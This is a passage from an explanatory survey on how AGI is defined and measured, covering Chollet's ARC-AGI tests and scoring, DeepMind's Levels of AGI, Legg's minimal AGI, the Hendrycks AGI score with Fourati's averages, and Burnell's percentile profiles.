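These quantities depend on the length of the shortest possible program, so in practice nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet recommends a simpler comparison, which is to take systems with similar starting knowledge, set a level of skill that all of them can reach, and see which gets there with the least experience. The tasks should be ones that people can learn, because he considers a universal intelligence, good at every conceivable problem, an unsound goal. Human intelligence isn't universal either, since people find their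 way around a flat map easily but are almost helpless in four dimensions.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in questions and answers, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter's question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult shows the difficulty. The child may adapt faster, but the adult can do far more, so a test of learning could favour the child even though an employer would hire the adult.

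Chollet says that his is not the "one true" definition and offers it as a guide for research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, makes a stronger claim. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and calls the automation of most economically valuable work "an incorrect measure of intelligence". That may be right about intelligence, but someone who wants to know whether machines can replace accountants has good reason to test them on accountancy, even if developers produced the skill by training on large amounts of data.

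### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of grids made of coloured cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to pick out the object that appears most often.

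The tasks require no language or facts about the world. They rely on ideas that children acquire very early, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the persistence of objects, which psychologists call core knowledge. Every task has a different rule and some tasks are private, which should make it hard to score well just by training on many examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

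Programs did far worse for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Making language models larger hardly helped, and rapid progress began only with models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

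Some of that progress may come from training on ARC data. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and did not mention the test's name or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code used in ARC tasks. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They cannot tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

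Keeping the test tasks private does not prevent this. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a developer can have a model invent tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, little in a private one may be new to the model. Even without memorizing any answers, the model would have had far more practice than a person who sees the test for the first time.

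### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Players know which controls are available, but nobody tells them what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions do not help.

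The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. In the game ka59, for instance, the player has to discover that they can switch between two characters, and then that winning depends on pushing and matching shapes.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against shortcuts. The designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rejected levels that random moves would win more often than once in 10,000 attempts. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions put together. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should be of limited use.

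The Foundation also tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they played. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people finished it. On this basis, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans".

A typical person cannot necessarily solve all of the games. In the study, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. Only two of 12 players finished one game, and only two of 14 finished another. These figures contradict Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. The private games are meant to be harder than the public ones.

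### Scoring a level

The score measures how many moves a player needs. For each level it is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%,

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can think for as long as it likes between them.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In official runs the last system would score 0%, because the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline.

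Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%.

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

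Because of the squaring, a model can finish every level of every game and still score low. If it took three times as many actions as the median player on each level, it would score only 11%. The extra 15% lets a system make up for a poor level with good ones, so it can reach 100% without matching people on every level.

At first the baseline was the second-best player's result on each level. In April the Foundation changed it to the median, because one lucky run could set an unfairly hard target. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The new baseline is more typical, but it still excludes everyone who failed the level.

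### From under 1% to 62.7%, and the dispute over memory

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50%. Two months later, the next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why. The models often identified what a control did but not how it could help them win. They also mistook new games for ones they knew. For example, GPT-5.5 treated one game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

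A model could win a level without understanding the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported the character. That level was forgiving enough for the mistake not to matter, but on the second the model kept the same assumption and never recovered.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and became the first major model to finish one of the games in a verified run. According to Alberto, the run cost nearly $20,000. He quotes the Foundation's finding that Sol almost always identified the basic mechanics but could not combine them into longer plans. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

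OpenAI then objected to the harness. Under the Foundation's standard conditions, a model keeps only its visible replies from one move to the next, and the harness discards its hidden reasoning. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and compressed long histories to fit in the model's memory. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

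The Foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. When people build their own insight into a harness, the score partly measures that insight. OpenAI, by contrast, had not designed its two settings for the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are open to every customer.

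Since September the Foundation has therefore tested models in two ways. The Standard harness still keeps only the visible notes, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features supplied by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

ARC Prize's Results page lists one score per model without showing which harness produced it. Its score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, almost exactly Astra's figure with the adapter, so the November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 probably come from the adapter too. The table shows earlier scores, for which the harness is clear.

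| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both of Astra's scores are useful. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. It also fits Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test the whole system that people will use.

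Memory seems to account for most of the gap. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared to 35.2% on the Standard harness.

### Recall, practice and adaptation

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It could not have memorized solutions to games that the Foundation kept private, or found them so quickly by trying moves at random. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes on each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

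This is strong evidence against the claim that models only recall answers. Altering old exam questions can show whether a model depends on familiar wording, but in these games the rules themselves were unfamiliar. The games also require almost no specialist knowledge, so they complement the mathematical proofs, which came from a field covered extensively in the models' training data.

The result fits poorly with the Foundation's own account of how models reason. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge. On that view, developers can automate a field when the model has read enough about it and a computer can check the answers exactly, as in programming. Human reasoning, according to the paper, does not depend on knowledge of the field. This overstates the difference, since people also reason better about familiar subjects, but the account did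 fit the models of the time, which were excellent at code and very poor at the games.

Before the launch, the Foundation had also expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency, thinking that even an AI system able to finish a game might need many more moves than a person. It revised that view in September, and now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

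One explanation is that models can now adapt outside the fields they know. Another is that developers have trained them on similar games, so that this kind of game is now familiar. A reader of Alberto's article predicted the second in July, arguing that companies would build large collections of similar games to train on, and that saturating the test by accumulating experience "defeats the purpose". The colour codes in Gemini's reasoning make this suspicion reasonable, although that evidence concerns the older puzzles and another company's model. ARC Prize reported nothing comparable in its analysis of Astra.

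The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out part of Chollet's formula. Counting moves measures the experience a system needs inside a new game, but not the priors it brings. A developer who trained a model on a million similar games could raise its score while lowering its intelligence by Chollet's formula. The human players also brought priors, including years of looking at objects and, for many of them, playing video games. Nobody has measured either side's priors, so the result shows that Astra can learn these games in fewer moves than people, but not that it is the more efficient learner overall.

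### Computing costs and the limits of the games

Counting moves also ignores the cost of thinking between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games used to test it. The human players received $115 per session plus $5 for each game they finished, and ARC Prize puts the basic fee at $12.78 per game attempted. If people finished 42% of the private games, as they did of the public ones, each finished game would cost about

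$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35.

The model therefore cost roughly ten times as much as the people. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with the price a company charges for its model is unfair because the price has to cover much more than electricity.

Chollet deliberately left computing, time and energy out of his formula, though he suggested that other researchers might add them. Whether the omission matters depends on the task. A chemist whose experiments each use up a rare sample would gladly pay for more computing to avoid one trial. A company sorting invoices can let software retry as often as it likes, so it will care about what the computing costs.

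The games are narrow because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite way to win. A shop manager has neither advantage, because customers change their minds and nobody tells the manager when the shop has been run well. ARC Prize accepts this objection. It said when it launched the test that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this in September, adding that it does not claim Astra is an AGI.

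AI systems do less well on more open-ended tests. Buntz (2026), in an R&D World article on Astra's scores, contrasts the games with an experiment in which AI agents worked independently as researchers for six days, with $3,000 each. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. The agents may have used weaker models than Astra, so the experiment does not show that Astra would fail. But it does show a difficulty that the games leave out, because a research idea, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 level, may have no solution.

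Chollet has a broader criterion that AI cannot meet by passing any single test. In December 2024, as Chollet and colleagues recall, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This suits the ARC Prize foundation, which keeps replacing its tests, but it makes AGI easier to rule out than to confirm. One such task shows that AGI has not arrived, whereas a failure to find one may only mean that the designers have run out of ideas. Designers can still find such tasks, including questions about overlapping keys and steaming mugs that some of the best models get wrong. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

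## Comparing AI with the range of human cognitive abilities

Jobs, exams and games each test only some abilities, and AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, very strong in some abilities and weak in others. A system that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people may still miscount the keys on a ring or forget a conversation once it ends. Several researchers therefore want to measure many abilities separately and compare each with human performance. They still have to decide how good the whole profile must be for a system to count as an AGI.

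### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, including Gubrud's and the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- What matters is what a system can do, not whether it thinks as people do or is conscious.
- An AGI needs both generality and performance. A model that attempts every task but often gets the answer wrong has only the first.
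- The tasks should be cognitive and "metacognitive". Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but an AGI can do without it.
- Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough, even if nobody has put it to use.
- Testers should choose tasks that people value in real life, even if a computer cannot easily score them.
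- A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, much as the levels of driving automation do for cars.

The scheme has two axes. Generality is either narrow or general, and performance has six levels. The examples in the table date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
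| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

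A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did mathematics and factual work at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier definitions, and placed OpenAI's charter definition at the Exceptional level. People may therefore agree on a system's level and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

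The scheme treats autonomy separately, so an Expert system would keep its level even if a hospital used it only as a consultant that answers doctors' questions. Under OpenAI's charter, by contrast, a system that is not highly autonomous cannot be an AGI.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't read Japanese, so a system that recognised a few characters would beat the median adult at reading it. The Levels compare the system with people who do read Japanese, which makes the standard meaningful but demanding. A Competent AGI has to match the typical translator at translation and the typical bookkeeper at accounts, and no single person can match specialists in most fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with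 Competent AGI. The two standards differ, because most adults have never drafted a contract, while the Levels would compare a system only with people who can.

The percentiles proved hard to apply even in "Levels of AGI", the paper that proposed them. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. The paper's own rule required a comparison with people who can draw. DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers, so it is doubtful that it beat 90% of illustrators.

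Morris and colleagues did not propose a fixed list of tasks with human scores, which would settle such cases. They argued that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, and that people from many disciplines and organisations should help choose the tasks. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. They declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too.

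These gaps can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and a system reaches the Competent level on 900 of them but fails the 100 that require learning something over several days. It has passed most of the tasks, yet it lacks the ability that Goertzel's book emphasized. Morris and colleagues call learning essential to generality, but leave open whether a system must pass any particular task. The Levels are therefore more useful for describing AI systems than for testing whether they are AGI.

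The generality axis is also coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels, the highest of which covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. On that scale, a system that could do all kinds of office work but not follow a piece of music would fall somewhere in the middle.

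### Shane Legg's minimal AGI

Legg, who co-wrote the Levels, also has a simpler scale of his own. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things "people can typically do". A lower standard would admit systems that fail at things we expect of anyone, and a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies, and is close to Hassabis's definition of AGI.

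He would test for minimal AGI in two phases:

1. The system takes thousands of tasks for which testers know how well people typically do. If it falls short on any of them, it is not a minimal AGI.
2. A team then spends a few months looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system. If it finds such a task, the system fails.

The second phase resembles Chollet's search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but Legg's version has a time limit, so a system can pass it.

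Morris and colleagues placed an earlier definition of Legg's at the Competent level, but minimal AGI differs from Competent AGI because it requires the performance of typical people instead of skilled ones and allows no exceptions. A system that matched skilled adults on 97% of tasks but couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram would be a Competent AGI but not a minimal one. A system that did everything only as well as an untrained person might be a minimal AGI but would be only an Emerging one on DeepMind's scale.

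Taken literally, the rule against exceptions would disqualify most people. A single person was wrong about 9% of the time even on the original questions in Humanity's First Exam, which the researchers kept because people find them easy. Legg can avoid this problem in the first phase by requiring a system to match the typical human score on each set of questions. The problem is harder to avoid in the second phase, where one failed task disqualifies a system. The team would have to show that the system fails the task consistently and that people rarely do.

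DeepMind has since run a similar public search. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam came with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. The contest was shorter than the search Legg proposed, and contestants generally cannot look inside the models.

In December 2025 Legg thought that no system was yet a minimal AGI. He said that systems still had difficulty learning new skills over a long period, as anyone starting a job has to do, and with visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. The results of Humanity's First Exam a year later support his point about visual reasoning, since most of the wrong answers came from misread pictures. Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years off and expected full AGI three to six years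 after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, supplied much of what the Levels lacked. It defines an AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AGI, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing.

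The abilities in the AGI score come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence that separates fluid from crystallized ability. Psychologists built the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The groups form broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The AGI score gives ten broad abilities 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

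| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list of digits while it changes | 2 | 4 |
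| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a user's preferences later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from an object in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech and keeping a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

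GPT-5's AGI score is 57% (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). More than half of those points come from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the areas that school exams mostly test. It scored 0 for storing new information in long-term memory.

No system can earn more than 10 points for one ability. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5, because the score measures only whether a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult. Strength beyond that level therefore can't make up for weakness in other abilities.

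The paper specifies tasks for each ability but is not a fixed benchmark. Anyone can assess a model by hand, and testers can substitute better tests as they appear. The paper also does not measure economic value, and the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. A well-educated adult does not know how to design a bridge or run a restaurant, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do most skilled jobs without training.

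In August 2026, the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, when no leading model could play the games that GPT-6 Astra later mastered. GPT-5 was tested in "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how long the model reasons, so it might have scored higher in a setting with more reasoning.

### Averages that penalise weak abilities

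Adding ten equally weighted scores gives their ordinary average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strong abilities compensate for missing ones. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth scores 90%, and so does a system with 90% in all ten. Fourati thinks the first system should score far lower, because a general intelligence needs every essential ability.

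Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, the average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

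GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the whole product zero, so its geometric mean is zero as well. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a tiny number, one millionth. With the scores in the table written as fractions, the geometric mean is then

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Fourati's own results differ slightly because they start from a total of 58% for GPT-5, whereas the paper's total is now 57%. Fourati recommends the final score, which averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

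| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Between ordinary and geometric (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the ordinary average and less than a quarter of the way by Fourati's score. Both measures would still agree on which systems are AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, and a system can reach 100% by any of these averages only with full marks in every ability. Their definition therefore already doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses. The choice of average matters for describing how far a system still has to go, or if the threshold is lowered to, say, 90%.

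GPT-5's geometric mean (15%) is lower than its ordinary average (57%) almost entirely because it scores 0% on memory storage. Without that ability, its ordinary average is 63% and its geometric mean is 58%, so unevenness among the other nine abilities lowers its score by only about five points. If storage rose to 30%, as Fourati supposes for an imaginary GPT-6, the ordinary average would rise to 60% and the geometric mean to 54%.

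The size of the drop also depends on the number that replaces zero. If Fourati had used 1% instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% instead of 15%, and its coherence-based score would be about 36% instead of 24%. Both replacement values mean "practically nothing" when a tester scores a memory test by hand. The 24% score is therefore a rough sign that something essential is missing, not a precise measure of the distance from AGI.

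Fourati checks these scores against results from two other reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to what its versions scored on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18%, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support for the scores because the percentages measure different things on different scales. By November 2026 the best model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that would be poor evidence that its cognitive profile was 95.8% complete.

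Whether a missing ability should count so heavily depends on what it prevents a system from doing. Fourati points out that people's abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory. Machines don't have to be built that way, and GPT-5 reasoned fairly well with no long-term storage. A geometric mean would give zero to a person with severe amnesia who can argue, calculate and tell jokes but remembers none of it the next day. Few people would say that this person had no general intelligence. But the person would be very hard to train for a new job, so the penalty makes more sense for those who think of AGI as a replacement for workers.

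### Whether human tests suit machines

A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits to learn about their working memory in general, but a computer can store a million digits without being able to follow the plot of a film. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computing systems, and said researchers should check their validity before including them in an AGI benchmark.

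A further problem is that psychologists identified these abilities through factor analysis, which relies on differences between people. If every adult could do something equally well, that skill would produce no differences, so the theory would omit it. Machines may fail at these universal skills because nobody thought to put them in a test.

*A Definition of AGI* has a partial reply. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so it is reasonable to start from the best-supported account of their abilities. The paper also tests many narrow abilities directly, which leaves less to infer from any one result. Its working memory tests, for example, include repeating digits, recalling voices, finding one's way around a space and answering questions about a long video, so a machine that passed them all would have shown much more than the ability to store many digits.

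Even so, a machine with a human-like score may not behave like a human. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces jagged profiles partly to missing metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own performance. People can recover from a series of errors even when a machine outperforms them at each separate step. Current models lack some of the processes behind human performance, so we often badly misjudge how they will do on the next task. This is a good reason to test metacognition itself, which is not listed separately among the ten abilities in the AGI score.

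Another dispute is whether to test a system with its tools. *A Definition of AGI* aims to test underlying abilities rather than tasks that a system can complete through "compensatory strategies". A model with a search engine may be able to look up every answer about the Congress of Vienna, so a test of the model's own memory has to withhold the search engine. But the boundary between a model and its tools is partly a product design choice, and users normally get both together. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could use OpenAI's memory features.

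Legg expects that a system might learn continually by first saving new information in a separate store and later training it into the model. If a test strictly banned anything outside the model, the first step would earn no credit. Burnell and colleagues would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time, and they take no position on how memory should work. This seems the better rule for memory storage, because a system that saves what a user said on Monday and uses it correctly on Friday has remembered it, wherever the file is. Searching the web is different, because the system never had to store the information.

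Test questions may also have been in a model's training data. This is less of a problem for tests of general knowledge, because people also learn facts by reading or hearing them. One sample question, for example, asks for the "Big Five" personality traits. It is a serious problem for tests of on-the-spot reasoning, because a puzzle is no longer new to a model that has seen its solution. *A Definition of AGI* allows testers to write new questions, but two testers may then give the same model different scores. DeepMind's newest proposal deals with this by using a common set of tasks and keeping it private.

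### DeepMind's profiles by percentile

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues argued that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

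The list gives much less weight to school subjects than the AGI score does, because neither mathematics nor reading and writing has a faculty of its own. It also includes some abilities that exams never test. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when one gets to the shop and discarding outdated information. Speed is not a faculty, since it depends partly on hardware, but testers should measure it on every task. The list also omits creativity, because judges disagree about what counts as good original work, though the framework covers some components of creativity, such as cognitive flexibility.

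Testing has three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. They vary in format and in difficulty for people, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

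The third stage makes raw scores easier to interpret by comparing them with people's scores. Suppose a system gets 80% on a set of attention tasks and 60% on a set of reasoning tasks. If the attention tasks were easy and 700 of 1,000 people scored above 80%, the system is at about the 30th percentile for attention. If only 100 of those people scored above 60% on the reasoning tasks, it is at about the 90th percentile for reasoning, even though its raw score was lower there.

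Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

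None of these profiles is labelled "AGI", but a system that lags behind people in any faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence. The weakest faculty is therefore decisive, as in Fourati's strictest averages, but this approach doesn't need an arbitrary substitute for zero.

A person above the median in all ten faculties would be unusually well-rounded, though not superhuman. If the ten were unrelated, the chance of being above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

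A machine with that profile would probably be far above the human median in most faculties, because its abilities improve at different rates and the strongest will pass the median long before the weakest reaches it. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

The framework still needs tests. Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving and some kinds of perception, but large gaps elsewhere, and many of the good benchmarks are public. DeepMind therefore launched a contest for new tests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and colleagues announced that it would cover the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April, and DeepMind promised the results for 1 June.

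In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes entering two sets of tests with a partner and winning the prize for executive functions. But a prize-winning test is only part of the first stage, and a profile also needs scores from a representative sample of people. The profiles in the March paper are for hypothetical systems. As of early December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real model, or the human scores needed to make one.

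Humanity's First Exam cannot provide human percentiles, because only four people answered each original question. Results from elsewhere are also incomplete. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the various proposals in September 2026, it found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence but no direct results for Astra on others.

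## The claims that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

Several prominent people have declared that AGI is here without waiting for anyone to measure a model's full cognitive profile. Their definitions differ, and the most recent declarations gave none.

### Generality without expert performance

The first detailed case that AGI had arrived came in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer completed in 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expected people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals as the first AGIs in the same way, despite the chatbots' invented citations and arithmetic mistakes.

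They found five kinds of generality in these models. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, perform many different tasks, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and use dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for a task nobody had trained them on. For example, a user could make up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites of equal length, such as "give" and "take", and ask for more of them. Earlier systems could perform only the tasks their engineers had chosen. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections.

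The claim therefore rests on a definition of AGI as competence across a broad range of tasks, including ones the designers did not foresee. The definition covers only "information tasks" that a person can do, that can be set and answered in words, and that have a measurable result. This excludes comforting a friend, which has no agreed measure of success, and mending a bicycle, which takes more than a written answer.

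Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not base their claim on exam results. They accepted that passing the professional exams did not make the models qualified to be lawyers or doctors, because developers often tune a model to the kind of question on the test. They also warned that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit arithmetic answer rises from 50% to 90%, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

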